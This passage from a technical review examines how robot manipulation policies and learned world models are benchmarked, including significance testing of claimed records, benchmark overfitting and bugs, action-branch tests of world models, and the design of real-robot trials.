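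The program that relied entirely on stored demonstrations had the smallest drop, although a large drop is often taken as a sign of memorisation. This is probably because most LIBERO-Plus changes leave the trained movement roughly correct. The program would probably do much worse on LIBERO-PRO's swapped objects.

Grachev and colleagues also measured how close actions were to the nearest training actions, and found that the VLAs' actions were closer than those of a human operator in held-out demonstrations. This is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because a policy that averages out the differences between operators would also produce actions near the middle of the training data.

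### Records that an average can't confirm

Many papers claim a new record because their policy's average score is slightly higher than the previous best. Whether such a gain could be luck depends on which episodes each policy completed, and most papers don't publish that. If both policies attempt the same episodes, a simple test uses

$$Z \approx \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

where b is the number of episodes that only the new policy completed, and c is the number that only the old one completed. The gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.645. (Jiang and colleagues' version includes a small correction for differences between tasks.)

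Suppose the old policy completes 475 of the 500 episodes in a LIBERO suite and the new one completes 485. If the new policy fails only in episodes where the old one also failed, b is 10 and c is 0, so Z is 3.2 and the gain is significant. If they never fail in the same episode, b is 25 and c is 15, so Z is 1.6 and the gain is not significant. The published averages are 95% and 97% in both cases.

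Jiang and colleagues calculated the least favourable pattern of outcomes consistent with each pair of published scores. They call a gain provably significant if it passes the significance test even in that case. Only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO (pooling three of its suites) and 19.7% on SimplerEnv passed. The shares were higher on RoboCasa (53.3%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7%), partly because fewer papers report results on these benchmarks and the scores are further apart. Many of the other gains may be real, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm them.

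A statistically significant improvement is harder to show when scores are already near 100%. A new policy has to reach 99.4% on a LIBERO suite to show a significant improvement over one that scores 98%. On SimplerEnv's 96 WidowX start states, the best published score is 97.9%, which is two more successes than X-VLA's 95.8%. If each policy ran once from every start state, that difference could not be significant, whichever start states each policy failed on.

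Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing the outcome of every episode. Other teams can't always recover those outcomes by repeating the run, even with the same policy and random seed. When Jiang and colleagues changed only the type of processor, the simulator's internal state diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks they tried. In one of them, a tiny difference at the first step reached the camera images at step 54 and the policy's actions at step 58, and the two runs ended differently.

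### Fitting the sample or the range

A policy can fit a test too closely in two ways. Suppose every test on the ball board uses the same ten ball positions, all near the middle, while the training positions cover the whole board. A policy that succeeds only at those ten positions has overfitted the sample. If it succeeds anywhere near the middle but fails towards the rim, it has overfitted the distribution, the narrow range the ten positions came from. Testing ten new positions near the middle would expose only the first problem, while testing positions from the whole board would also expose the second.

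Jiang and colleagues ran both tests on CALVIN. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always starts them in the same places. The table shows the average number of instructions completed out of five.

| Policy | Official test | New instruction chains | New block positions from the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
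| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

New chains of instructions barely changed performance, so the policies had not overfitted the official chains. With new block positions, X-VLA completed about one fewer instruction per chain, and the share of chains it completed fell from 70.9% to 45.9%.

Jiang and colleagues interpret these drops as distribution overfitting, but other explanations are possible. The fixed positions may be easier, for example because the arm can reach them without bumping into anything. The test also takes place in scene D, where the policies never trained, so they had not seen even the familiar positions in that scene. Repeating the test in scenes A, B and C would remove the second explanation.

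They also note that newer policies lost more, which would fit gradual adaptation to the benchmark. But the losses are similar as a share of the original score, at 25%, 23% and 21%, and three policies are too few to establish a trend.

The SimplerEnv tests used three changes to the block-stacking task that also occur in the training recordings. Reversing the instruction reduced the success rates of the two weaker policies by 11 and 9 percentage points. Starting the blocks on top of other blocks instead of on the table reduced X-VLA's success rate from 59.7% to 31.3% and Dexbotic's from 44.8% to 27.4%. The third change redrew the block positions and the arm's starting pose. Only six of the 12 combinations of policy and change showed a clear drop. Even for those six, the confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because each policy's 288 baseline rollouts repeat the same 24 start states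 12 times.

The evidence that raised blocks are familiar is also indirect. It comes from a search of the training instructions for words such as "tower", which appears in 282 of 53,192 demonstrations. The search doesn't show how often a demonstration began with the blocks raised.

Jiang and colleagues found no sign of sample overfitting on LIBERO. They drew new start states from the same generator and ran three policies for 10,000 rollouts each. Success rates changed by −0.6, +0.3 and −0.1 percentage points.

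LIBERO's official start states vary less than its task files specify. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, found that the LIBERO-Object files specify a 5 cm square for each target object, but in six of the ten tasks the object always starts at the same point. They built a controller that receives no images and reaches for the object's average position in each task. On one task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 rollouts with the official start states, but in only 10 of 30 when the object could start anywhere in the square. A version given the object's true position succeeded in all 30 rollouts with the varied starts, so the new positions were reachable.

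Allada and colleagues did not show that trained policies rely on the fixed positions. If Jiang and colleagues' generator places objects across the full squares, their result suggests that the policies don't rely on them, since a 10-point loss on LIBERO-Object would have lowered the four-suite average by 2.5 points. If the generator barely changes where the objects start, the new start states couldn't have revealed such reliance.

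### Training next to the test

SimplerEnv tests policies in a simulator but doesn't restrict their training data. Policies usually train on real recordings, so a high score suggests that they can cope with the large change from real scenes to simulated ones. A team can avoid that change by collecting training data in the simulator.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained policies on scenes close to the benchmark's official start states. For each of the four WidowX tasks, they used a scripted controller to record 120 demonstrations, five around each of the 24 start states. The objects were within 2.5 mm of their official positions along each axis and turned by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate network with 22 million parameters on each task. Together, the four networks succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts (94.8%). The reported result for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and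 broad pretraining, is 92 of 96.

The small network in the first table, which trained on the real recordings, scored 0% on the same test. Its design was slightly different, but the contrast suggests that the location of the training data mattered far more than network size. The 94.8% result shows only that such a score is possible without broad training. It isn't an unbiased estimate, because Jiang and colleagues adjusted the scripted demonstrations to get a high score.

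Test start states are millimetres away from training ones, which creates a problem similar to that of a frame-level split. To prevent it, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a benchmark either restrict the training data or require teams to report how close their data are to the test data.

### Drops inside and outside the training range

High LIBERO scores overstate robustness, if robustness means success in changed scenes. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws this conclusion from the drops on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, which researchers usually treat as proof that ordinary LIBERO scores are misleading. The drops don't establish that the policies overfitted the LIBERO test. As Jiang and colleagues point out, many of the changed scenes lie outside the training data, so a drop may only show weak generalisation. A drop inside the training range is better evidence of overfitting,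 provided the new conditions aren't harder.

Whether a change is familiar to a policy depends on the policy's training data as well as the test. RoboTwin 2.0's randomized scenes have extra objects and new textures. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) treats them as a test of familiar variation, because its policies train on 25,000 randomized demonstrations. *La-JEPA* (2026) compares policies trained with and without such demonstrations.

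| Policy | Clean training: clean scenes | Clean training: randomized scenes | Full training: clean scenes | Full training: randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La-JEPA S | 85.5% | 33.9% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-RobotManip, no robot pretraining | 71.6% | 22.6% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 77.8% | 1.9% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

With full training, the difference between clean and randomized scenes disappears. The full training set is also about ten times larger, but the added variety probably explains most of the improvement, because La-JEPA S gained only 3.7 points in clean scenes and 55.5 in randomized ones. Fast-WAM is the worst of the three policies in randomized scenes after clean training and the best after full training. A team that can record the conditions at its own site might therefore choose a different policy from a team that can't.

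### Faults in the benchmarks

Some drops in score come from mistakes in the benchmark. According to *La-JEPA*, the stray file-name text in LIBERO-Plus instructions affects 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks. Correcting the instructions raised Fast-WAM's score by 19.3 points but changed the scores of policies built on vision-language models by at most 1.4 points, so the mistake explains little of the drop for most VLAs. *Faster and Better?* (2026) lists 22 bugs across several benchmarks, including LIBERO-PRO scenes that load old start states and put objects in positions that don't match the new scene. These bugs may cause some of the policy failures on LIBERO-PRO.

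The program that decides whether a rollout succeeded can also be wrong, and Jiang and colleagues did not check for this. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for mismatches between the instructions and the success checks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. They recreated the suspected errors in simulation and confirmed 61 faults across 49 of 142 tasks. In 40 cases the check accepted a failure, and in 21 it rejected a success.

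In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to press a bell, but the success check also passes a gripper that stops above it. With a corrected check, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and π0.5's fell to zero. Average scores changed less. Corrected checks lowered them by 2.7 to 3.9 points on RoboTwin and raised one policy's by 9.1 points on RoboDojo, while the policy rankings on all three benchmarks stayed the same. Song and colleagues' results therefore give more reason to distrust the success rate on a single task than the overall order of the policies.

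Faults in the simulated physics may also affect how policies rank. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) compares RoboTwin's ranking of five policies with their ranking on a real two-armed robot. The correlation was 0.40 with the released physics engine and 0.97 after a repair. But the top four policies each succeeded in 20 to 24 of 30 trials on the real robot, so their order there could easily be luck.

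*RoboLab* (2026) reports better agreement for another simulated benchmark, which ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena's real-robot trials. With only four policies, this is moderate evidence that a simulator can rank policies correctly. It is weaker evidence about success rates, because RoboArena scores policies by comparing them with each other rather than measuring how often each one succeeds.

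## Tests of whether a model predicts the result of other actions

A physics simulator can only test a policy in scenes that someone has built. A world model learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after a given action, so a team can start from a few images of a new scene and run a policy in the predicted video. Teams use these models to rank policies without running a robot, to choose between actions, and to train policies further. All three uses depend on predicting the results of actions that nobody recorded.

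A model trained mostly on successful grasps may show the ball rising whatever the gripper does. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes this tendency in robot world models and warns that it makes policy evaluations too optimistic.

### Several actions from the same start

An action-branch test checks for this error. The robot executes several action sequences from the same start, and the evaluator records where the ball ends up, what the gripper touched and whether the task succeeded each time. The model receives the same starting images with each sequence, and the evaluator compares its predictions with the recorded results. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a robot world model, lists such a test as future work and suggests also checking whether the model ranks the actions in the right order.

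Yu and colleagues define the average error over branches as

$$\text{IPE}=\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim Q}\left[d\big(\Phi(\hat\tau),\Phi(\tau)\big)\right]$$

Here Q is the set of starting histories h and action sequences a, τ is what really happened, and τ̂ is the prediction. The function Φ extracts the features that matter for the task, such as object positions or contacts, and d measures how far apart the two sets of features are. Because d compares only these features, predicting the wrong wall colour does not count against a model.

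They also compare pairs of actions. If two actions lead to real outcomes 10 cm apart, the predicted outcomes should be about 10 cm apart too. The table applies both measures to two imaginary models of the ball task, with the ball's final height as the only feature.

| Action | Real height | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gripper around the ball | 10 cm | 10 cm | 12 cm |
| Keep the gripper open | 0 cm | 10 cm | 2 cm |
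| Close it 3 cm too far to the left | 0 cm | 10 cm | 2 cm |
| Average error over the branches | – | 6.7 cm | 2 cm |
| Difference between the centred and off-centre grasps | 10 cm | 0 cm | 10 cm |

On recordings that contain only the successful grasp, model A has no error and model B is wrong by 2 cm. But model A is useless for choosing an action because it predicts the same result for every action. The difference between two predicted outcomes isn't enough by itself either. A model that predicted the ball would rise only after the off-centre grasp would also give a difference of 10 cm, and only its branch error would reveal the mistake.

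Real outcomes vary even when the start looks the same, so each branch needs several repetitions. The recordings can't replace these runs unless they meet the conditions on confounding and coverage described in the theory section. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) points out that even then, recordings with one action per situation show the average effect of switching actions but not how often the switch would turn a success into a failure.

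### Policies that the model has not seen

A policy chooses its own actions, so the choice of policies also determines how hard the test is. Yu and colleagues' protocol uses four sets.

| Policies | Example in the ball task | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data-collecting | The operator who recorded the demonstrations | Accuracy on familiar behaviour |
| Fixed reference | A weak, a medium and a strong policy | Whether the model ranks them correctly |
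| Shifted | A policy that approaches the ball from the other side | Accuracy on behaviour absent from the recordings |
| Optimised inside the model | A policy trained to succeed in the predicted videos | Whether the training exploited the model's errors |

Optimisation is the severest test because it searches for whatever the model scores highly, including actions that the model wrongly predicts will work. Yu and colleagues measure the damage with an exploitability gap:

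$$\text{XGap}=\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$$

Here π̂ is the policy optimised inside the model, Ĵ is its predicted performance and J is its real performance. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of real rollouts and the model predicts 62%. After training inside the model, its predicted success rises to 95% but its real success rises only to 65%. The model now overestimates success by 30 percentage points, and the policy has really improved by 5. An evaluator who checked only the original policy would have found an error of 2 points and trusted the model.

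The predicted success rate of the highest-scoring policy can exceed its real success rate even if the model's errors average out to zero, just as the best-scoring of several equally good checkpoints scores too high through luck. If every candidate policy succeeds half the time and the model's random errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest estimate averages about 69% among 20 candidates and 82% among 1,000. Searching more candidates widens the gap even though the model's average accuracy stays the same.

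This is why *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ranking policies from optimising them. A learned simulator may be good enough to rank existing policies but unsafe for training new ones if training can exploit its mistakes.

### How often researchers run these tests

Yu and colleagues surveyed which measurements recent papers on world models report. About forty of the papers use a model to train policies, evaluate them, plan or generate training data. The most common measurements are similarity to recorded video and the final success of a policy that used the model. About a dozen papers check whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly, and essentially none report an exploitability gap. Yu and colleagues took these counts from their own summary tables without auditing every appendix, so a few papers may be misclassified.

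A policy's final success rate is hard to interpret without the gap between its predicted and real success. *WoVR* (2026) reports that WMPO, an earlier method of training policies inside a world model, raised real success by 13.4 percentage points on one type of robot arm but only 3.4 on a noisier one. *WoVR* suggests that the model's false predictions limited the second gain. With three tasks and 30 trials per task, 3.4 points is about three extra successes in 90, so the policy may not have improved at all. Comparing its predicted and real success rates would show whether false predictions were the problem.

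The obvious objection to the full protocol is that it's impractical on real robots, where nobody can restore a scene exactly. Yu and colleagues accept this and propose a smaller version with three parts:

- Execute a few action branches on a handful of tabletop tasks, and compare simple features such as the positions of the gripper and the object.
- Run three to five reference policies of clearly different strength, and compare their real and predicted success rates, with confidence intervals.
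- Execute the action sequences that an optimiser scored highest inside the model, and report whether they work.

On the ball board, the first part would take 50 minutes of robot time, plus the time to reset the board. That covers 100 runs of 30 seconds each, with five starting positions, four actions from each position, and five repetitions of each action. The repetitions would show how much the outcome varies when a person puts the ball back by hand. If the same grasp succeeds three times out of five, a single run can't show whether the model was wrong.

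Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this version is weaker because it can't measure the exploitability gap precisely or support a large search for the model's worst errors. They also call their stronger recommendations partly aspirational for real robots. But they argue that even the small version would add evidence that current papers almost never contain.

### WorldOracle: predictions against real executions

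Two projects from October 2026 cover different parts of the protocol. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with 335 real episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. People operated two types of robot, the AgiBot G2 and YAM, in 175 episodes and performed the tasks with their own hands in another 100. A π0.5 policy controlled the AgiBot in the remaining 60.

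The human-operated episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail. The model receives the first images and all the recorded commands, and generates the whole video. A vision-language model checks the predicted image at the end of each attempt against statements about the real outcome, such as that the gripper is holding the green cup. A separate score measures how closely the arm and the objects in the generated video follow their real paths.

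The table gives both scores, out of 100, for three of the seven models tested. The first number in each cell is the outcome score and the second is the path score.

| Episodes | GE-Sim 2.0 | Cosmos 3 | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, human-operated, first 30 seconds | 72.5 / 81.4 | 53.1 / 67.4 | 55.6 / 54.0 |
| AgiBot, human-operated, whole episode | 60.3 / 73.5 | 33.4 / 25.3 | 42.1 / 37.6 |
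| AgiBot, controlled by π0.5, whole episode | 57.0 / 78.7 | 34.3 / 59.8 | 62.2 / 51.6 |
| YAM, human-operated, whole episode | 49.4 / 59.8 | 62.9 / 34.6 | 53.4 / 38.7 |

A model can reproduce the movement well and still predict the wrong result. On YAM, GE-Sim 2.0 followed the real paths much better than Cosmos 3 but scored 13.5 points lower on outcomes. On the episodes controlled by π0.5, GE-Sim 2.0 had a higher path score than IRASim but a lower outcome score, although this difference in outcomes could be due to chance.

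The AgiBot scores also fell as the videos got longer. Each model continues from its own predicted images, so one falsely predicted grasp can make the rest of the episode wrong, and a short test would miss most of the resulting errors. For example, if the video shows the fruit in the bowl when it is really still on the table, later attempts start from the wrong scene.

The outcome scores are hard to judge because they average over successful and failed attempts. With 40% failures and one statement per attempt, a model that always showed success would score about 60. The real baseline depends on the statements, but a separate score for failed attempts would show more clearly whether a model predicts failure.

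WorldOracle is also not a full action-branch test, because it has only one executed action sequence for each starting scene. It can be used to check whether a model correctly predicted a failed grasp, but not whether the model would have predicted success if the gripper had closed 3 cm further to the right.

### DreamTrue: altered actions without real outcomes

Li and colleagues altered recorded AgiBot movements by shifting or turning the gripper's final pose and calculating a new path to it from the same start. This gave 160 action sequences across 54 tasks. Six models each generated a video for every sequence. Three people who didn't know which model had made each video looked for defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. Li and colleagues counted a video as defective if at least two of the three people agreed.

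The table compares these defects with the models' accuracy on recorded actions, measured by PSNR as in the film experiment. It shows DreamTrue before and after a second stage of training, in which a learned judge penalised defects in videos of recorded and altered actions.

| Model | PSNR with recorded actions | Videos with interaction defects, altered actions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
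| Genie Envisioner | 20.72 dB | 54.4% | 47–62% |
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.17 dB | 48.1% | 41–56% |
| DreamDojo | 19.27 dB | 16.3% | 11–23% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.91 dB | 7.5% | 4–13% |
| DreamTrue, first stage | 22.66 dB | 48.1% | 41–56% |
| DreamTrue, both stages | 23.06 dB | 6.3% | 3–11% |

After its first stage, DreamTrue predicted recorded actions more accurately than any of the four older models, but nearly half its videos of altered actions had interaction defects. An evaluator who tested only on held-out recordings would have chosen it over GE-Sim 2.0, which had defects in 7.5% of its videos. The second stage removed most of DreamTrue's defects but raised its PSNR by only 0.4 dB. DreamTrue ended with 10 defective videos and GE-Sim 2.0 had 12, a difference too small to show which model is better.

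Nobody executed the altered actions on a robot, so a video without defects can still be wrong. If the video shows the gripper missing a cup that it would have caught in reality, the cup stays on the table and the scene looks plausible. A model could therefore reduce its defects by predicting too many failures. Executing some of the 160 sequences on a robot from matching starts would make this an action-branch test.

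A second experiment in *DreamTrue* does have known outcomes, from the simulator RoboTwin 2.0. Four VLAs each attempted 60 scenarios and succeeded in 96 of the 240 episodes. DreamTrue and an older world model, Ctrl-World, then generated videos from the starting images and the policies' actions, and people judged whether each video showed a success.

Ctrl-World showed success in 26 of the 144 failed episodes, and DreamTrue in 12. DreamTrue estimated 97 successes overall when the actual number was 96, partly because its 12 false successes nearly cancelled its 11 false failures. Its estimated success rate for a single combination of task, policy and setting was off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World. DreamTrue was trained partly on RoboTwin recordings, so the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar simulator or robot.

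### Ranking policies without a robot

Several teams report that a world model can reproduce a ranking of policies from real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight RoboArena policies inside a world model and obtained nearly the same order as the real leaderboard, using about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The agreement improved with more trials across different scenes and tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model designed to predict failures as well as successes. For six RoboArena policies in 90 matched sessions each, its predicted success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

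The two tests differ in where the actions came from. In *RoboWorld*, each policy responded to the predicted images, as it would have to in a new scene. In the other test, the model received the action sequence for each session. If those actions come from a real run, they can reveal part of the outcome. For example, a robot that misses a cup may reach for it again, so a model could learn that a second reach usually means the first one failed. The DreamTrue experiment with RoboTwin has the same weakness.

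*AnyRank* (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion after comparing the real performance of seven RoboArena policies with Ctrl-World rollouts in 40 randomly chosen scenes. The overall correlation was high, but it depended on including one policy, PG-Bin, and the rollouts were little help in ranking the other six. Different world models and numbers of trials may explain part of the disagreement with *RoboWorld*, but a correlation can also be high mainly because one policy scores far from the rest. The same problem affected the comparison of driving planners, whose scores were widely spread.

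A ranking can also depend on how the model generates its video. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. With only two refinement steps per prediction, Octo scored above OpenVLA in the models whose image encodings were trained only for reconstruction, the reverse of the real order. The order stayed correct in the two models whose encodings were also trained to capture change over time. A team that reduces steps to save computing time should therefore recheck the ranking.

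Agreement on one set of policies doesn't guarantee agreement on another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the video. Yu and colleagues' protocol includes shifted and optimised policies for this reason.

### Rankings in changed scenes

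The most direct test of a world model in changed scenes is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind adapted the Veo 2 video generator to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks.

In familiar scenes, the predicted ranking of the eight policies closely matched the real ranking across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but the predicted success rates were too low. A team could therefore use the model to choose between policies but not to estimate how often the chosen one will fail.

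To test changed scenes, the researchers edited an overhead image of the table. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. Another version of the video generator produced the other three camera views. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could and ran five of the policies there.

For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across the kinds of change was 0.86. If it was calculated from only the four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this high about 7% of the time. The reported mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.06. MMRV takes the largest real difference in success between each condition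 and any condition the model ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across conditions. With four conditions and one reversed pair, an MMRV of 0.06 would mean that the real success rates of that pair differed by 12 percentage points.

The model also predicted how the five policies would compare under each change, most reliably with new backgrounds and toys. All five did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

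The generated videos showed why some rollouts failed. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a familiar banana, much like the VLAs that continued their trained task. The researchers also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and a real trial with props reproduced the behaviour. Finding such cases in video first is much safer than looking for them with people near a moving robot.

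Each rollout lasted only eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The model was poor at predicting contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video an extra object appeared from nowhere. WorldOracle's results suggest that longer tasks would be harder to predict.

### Image quality as a substitute

Action branches and real trials are expensive, while software can measure image quality automatically. One objection to Yu and colleagues' position is that better-looking video sometimes goes with a more useful model. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained a policy for the LIBERO-Object tasks inside three versions of a world model. The version with the worst video quality raised the policy's success by 0.8 points, and the two better versions raised it by 13.8 and 33.4 points.

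The version with the largest gain had also trained on recordings of the target tasks. Those recordings could have improved both the images and the predicted effects of actions, just as extra demonstrations improved both offline error and success in Cowling's study. The example shows that image quality and action prediction can improve together, but not that image quality would identify the better of two models trained on the same data.

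Yu and colleagues accept image quality as a proxy only after someone has checked it against real decisions. In two benchmarks that measured both video quality and usefulness, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, the models with the best video were not reliably the most useful. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend that good images never make up for failing a test of action effects, outcomes or policy ranking. They limit this advice to models meant for decision-making, since image quality may be the right measure for a model that only has to generate video.

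*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a much larger comparison. The researchers took 324,000 short segments of generated video from more than 100 teams in a competition and chained them into complete robot runs of 20 to 30 segments. People scored each run from 0 to 3. A run with the correct outcome scored 3 if the video was accurate and 2 if it was distorted, while a run with the wrong outcome scored 1 if the video looked good and 0 if it didn't. The paper concludes that following the actions faithfully over a long run matters more than short-term realism.

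Their scale still mixes the two qualities. A model that always predicts the correct outcome but in distorted video averages 2.0, as does a model that is accurate in two thirds of runs and fails completely in the rest. The first model is clearly better for choosing a policy. Reporting the share of runs with the correct outcome would show this difference, 100% against 67%.

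## Trials on real robots, field records and the decision to deploy

A simulator or world model can narrow the choice to a few policies, but someone has to run those on the robot before relying on them. Real runs are slow, and a change in daylight or a lenient evaluator can affect the results more than the difference between two policies does.

### Running a fair comparison

Much of the current advice on real trials comes from the 2024 recommendations of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, which cover how to divide the work and set up the scene. The person who designed the behaviour writes the success criterion, and someone else applies it, which exposes vague wording. The people who recorded the demonstrations don't evaluate either, because they know how to arrange the scene so that the robot does well. Before each run, the evaluator restores the same start conditions using marks on the table or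 a reference photograph overlaid on the live camera image. Each session alternates between the policies, and the evaluator doesn't know which one is running.

If one policy is tested in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the effect of a change in light could be mistaken for a difference between the policies. An evaluator who knows which policy is new might count its ambiguous runs as successes.

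Kress-Gazit and colleagues show why start conditions matter by testing two policies that fold a T-shirt. Each policy ran five times from each of five starting arrangements, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A test that used only the three easy arrangements would have recorded 30 successes in 30 runs across the two policies.

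Fixed starts also reveal changes in the laboratory. After a reorganisation, the first policy failed in all eight runs from four arrangements where it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. Four of the eight runs used arrangements from which it had never failed. A policy with a 65% success rate would fail every run in about one of 4,400 sets of eight runs, so something in the room had almost certainly changed.

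The evaluator should also record which steps the robot completed and how it failed. The table shows part of such a record for three policies that flip a pancake and serve it on a plate.

| Policy | Flipped the pancake | Picked it up afterwards | Completed the task | Hit something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| B | 16 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
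| C | 23 of 23 | 5 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

Policy C always flips the pancake and needs work on only one step, though its success rate alone makes it look useless. Policy B succeeds far more often than C, but it was the only policy that hit anything.

Toyota Research Institute applied this advice on a larger scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), running 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. For each starting arrangement, the evaluator ran every policy once, with the policies in random order, before moving on to the next.

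A separate group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, some of them from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with 6.3% of the answers about individual steps. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed half the time, which is the level the team aimed for, but they would make it hard to distinguish a policy that fails once in 100 runs from one that fails three times.

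### Trials in unfamiliar places

*π0.5* (2025), which introduced the VLA of the same name, describes tests in three real homes absent from the model's training data. Two-armed mobile robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials per task. The researchers report that the policy consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in each home, many lasting two to five minutes.

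They also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and tested the resulting policies in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally improved with more locations. With 104, the policy did about as well as a version that had trained on recordings from the test rooms, so the performance gap between the scene-level and episode-level splits described at the start had nearly closed.

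The score in these tests was the share of steps completed, which gives partial credit for unfinished runs, unlike a success rate. Clearing four dishes earns eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for placing it. A policy that always stopped after two dishes would score 50%, as would one that cleared all four in half its runs and did nothing in the rest. The researchers excluded runs they had cancelled because of robot failures or lack of time. If a policy's own movements caused some of those failures, excluding those runs would make the policy look more reliable than it was.

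The Toyota team compared policies trained from scratch on one task with policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations and then fine-tuned. On real-robot tasks in the pretraining data, the pretrained policies did better overall, both in the nominal condition and after changes to the robot station or the objects. With 50 trials, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about ±14 points, so there was often no clear winner on a single task. The pretrained policies were clearly better on two of three tasks in the nominal condition and two of five with changes.

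The pattern was stronger in the team's simulated tests, which had 200 runs per task. The pretrained policies were clearly better in 3 of 16 tasks in the nominal condition and in 10 of 16 after changes to the scene. A team that tested only the nominal condition would have missed most of the benefit of pretraining.

Changing the scene can also remove a failure, so the nominal condition isn't always the easiest one. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the robot running the pretrained policy never left its start pose in 89 of 200 nominal runs, but this didn't happen in the changed scenes. The failure resembles the one in Cowling's rollouts, where some arms never started moving.

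Kim and colleagues compared five versions of π0.5 in 420 blind trials on real robots. Four of the versions had also learned to predict how the main camera's view would change. The ordinary version succeeded in 71% of runs on familiar bowl tasks, 53% on bowl tasks with a blurred main camera, and 39% on a pot task with unseen layouts. Of the other four, the one that did best overall reached 95%, 80% and 64%.

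The fall from 71% to 39% doesn't measure the effect of the layout alone. The pot task also requires the robot to lift a lid by a small, shiny knob, and the comparison included no familiar pot layouts. In 25 of the 28 matched blocks, two versions ran later than the other three, so changes in the room could have affected their results.

Runtime interventions on real robots are less common. In *HyperSim* (2026), a person abruptly changed the state of the target object while π0 was controlling the arm. A version trained on real demonstrations and ordinary simulated ones succeeded in 25% of runs. Versions whose simulated demonstrations included such disturbances succeeded in 60%. As with the obstacle training on LIBERO-Pro2.0, these versions had been trained on the kind of disturbance used in the test.

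### Comparing policies across many sites

A single laboratory can test policies in only a few rooms, so *RoboArena* (2025) let evaluators at several institutions choose their own tasks and places. Each evaluator ran two anonymous policies in the same scene and recorded which did better. More than 600 such comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site did.

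Because both policies in a comparison are tested in the same scene, a difficult room doesn't count against either. But a policy that succeeds in only 30% of runs can still rank first if the others do worse.

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents, which received no training on the specific tasks. The agents did about as well as the VLAs, but no system completed open-ended tasks reliably.

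In a second set of tests, the VLAs received 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, recorded at the test site with the same robot. This substantially changed the rankings on all three robots used in both sets. The second kind of test is therefore more useful to a team that can record demonstrations at its own site, and the first to a team that can't.

The best policy also depended on the robot. After the extra training, GR00T N1.7 came first on the low-cost SO-101 arm, while π0.5 came first on the Franka arm and on a two-armed robot. The rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. On a humanoid robot, average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, but no policy completed any of the five tasks, so even the top-ranked policy would be unfit for the job.

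### Whether simulated changes predict real ones

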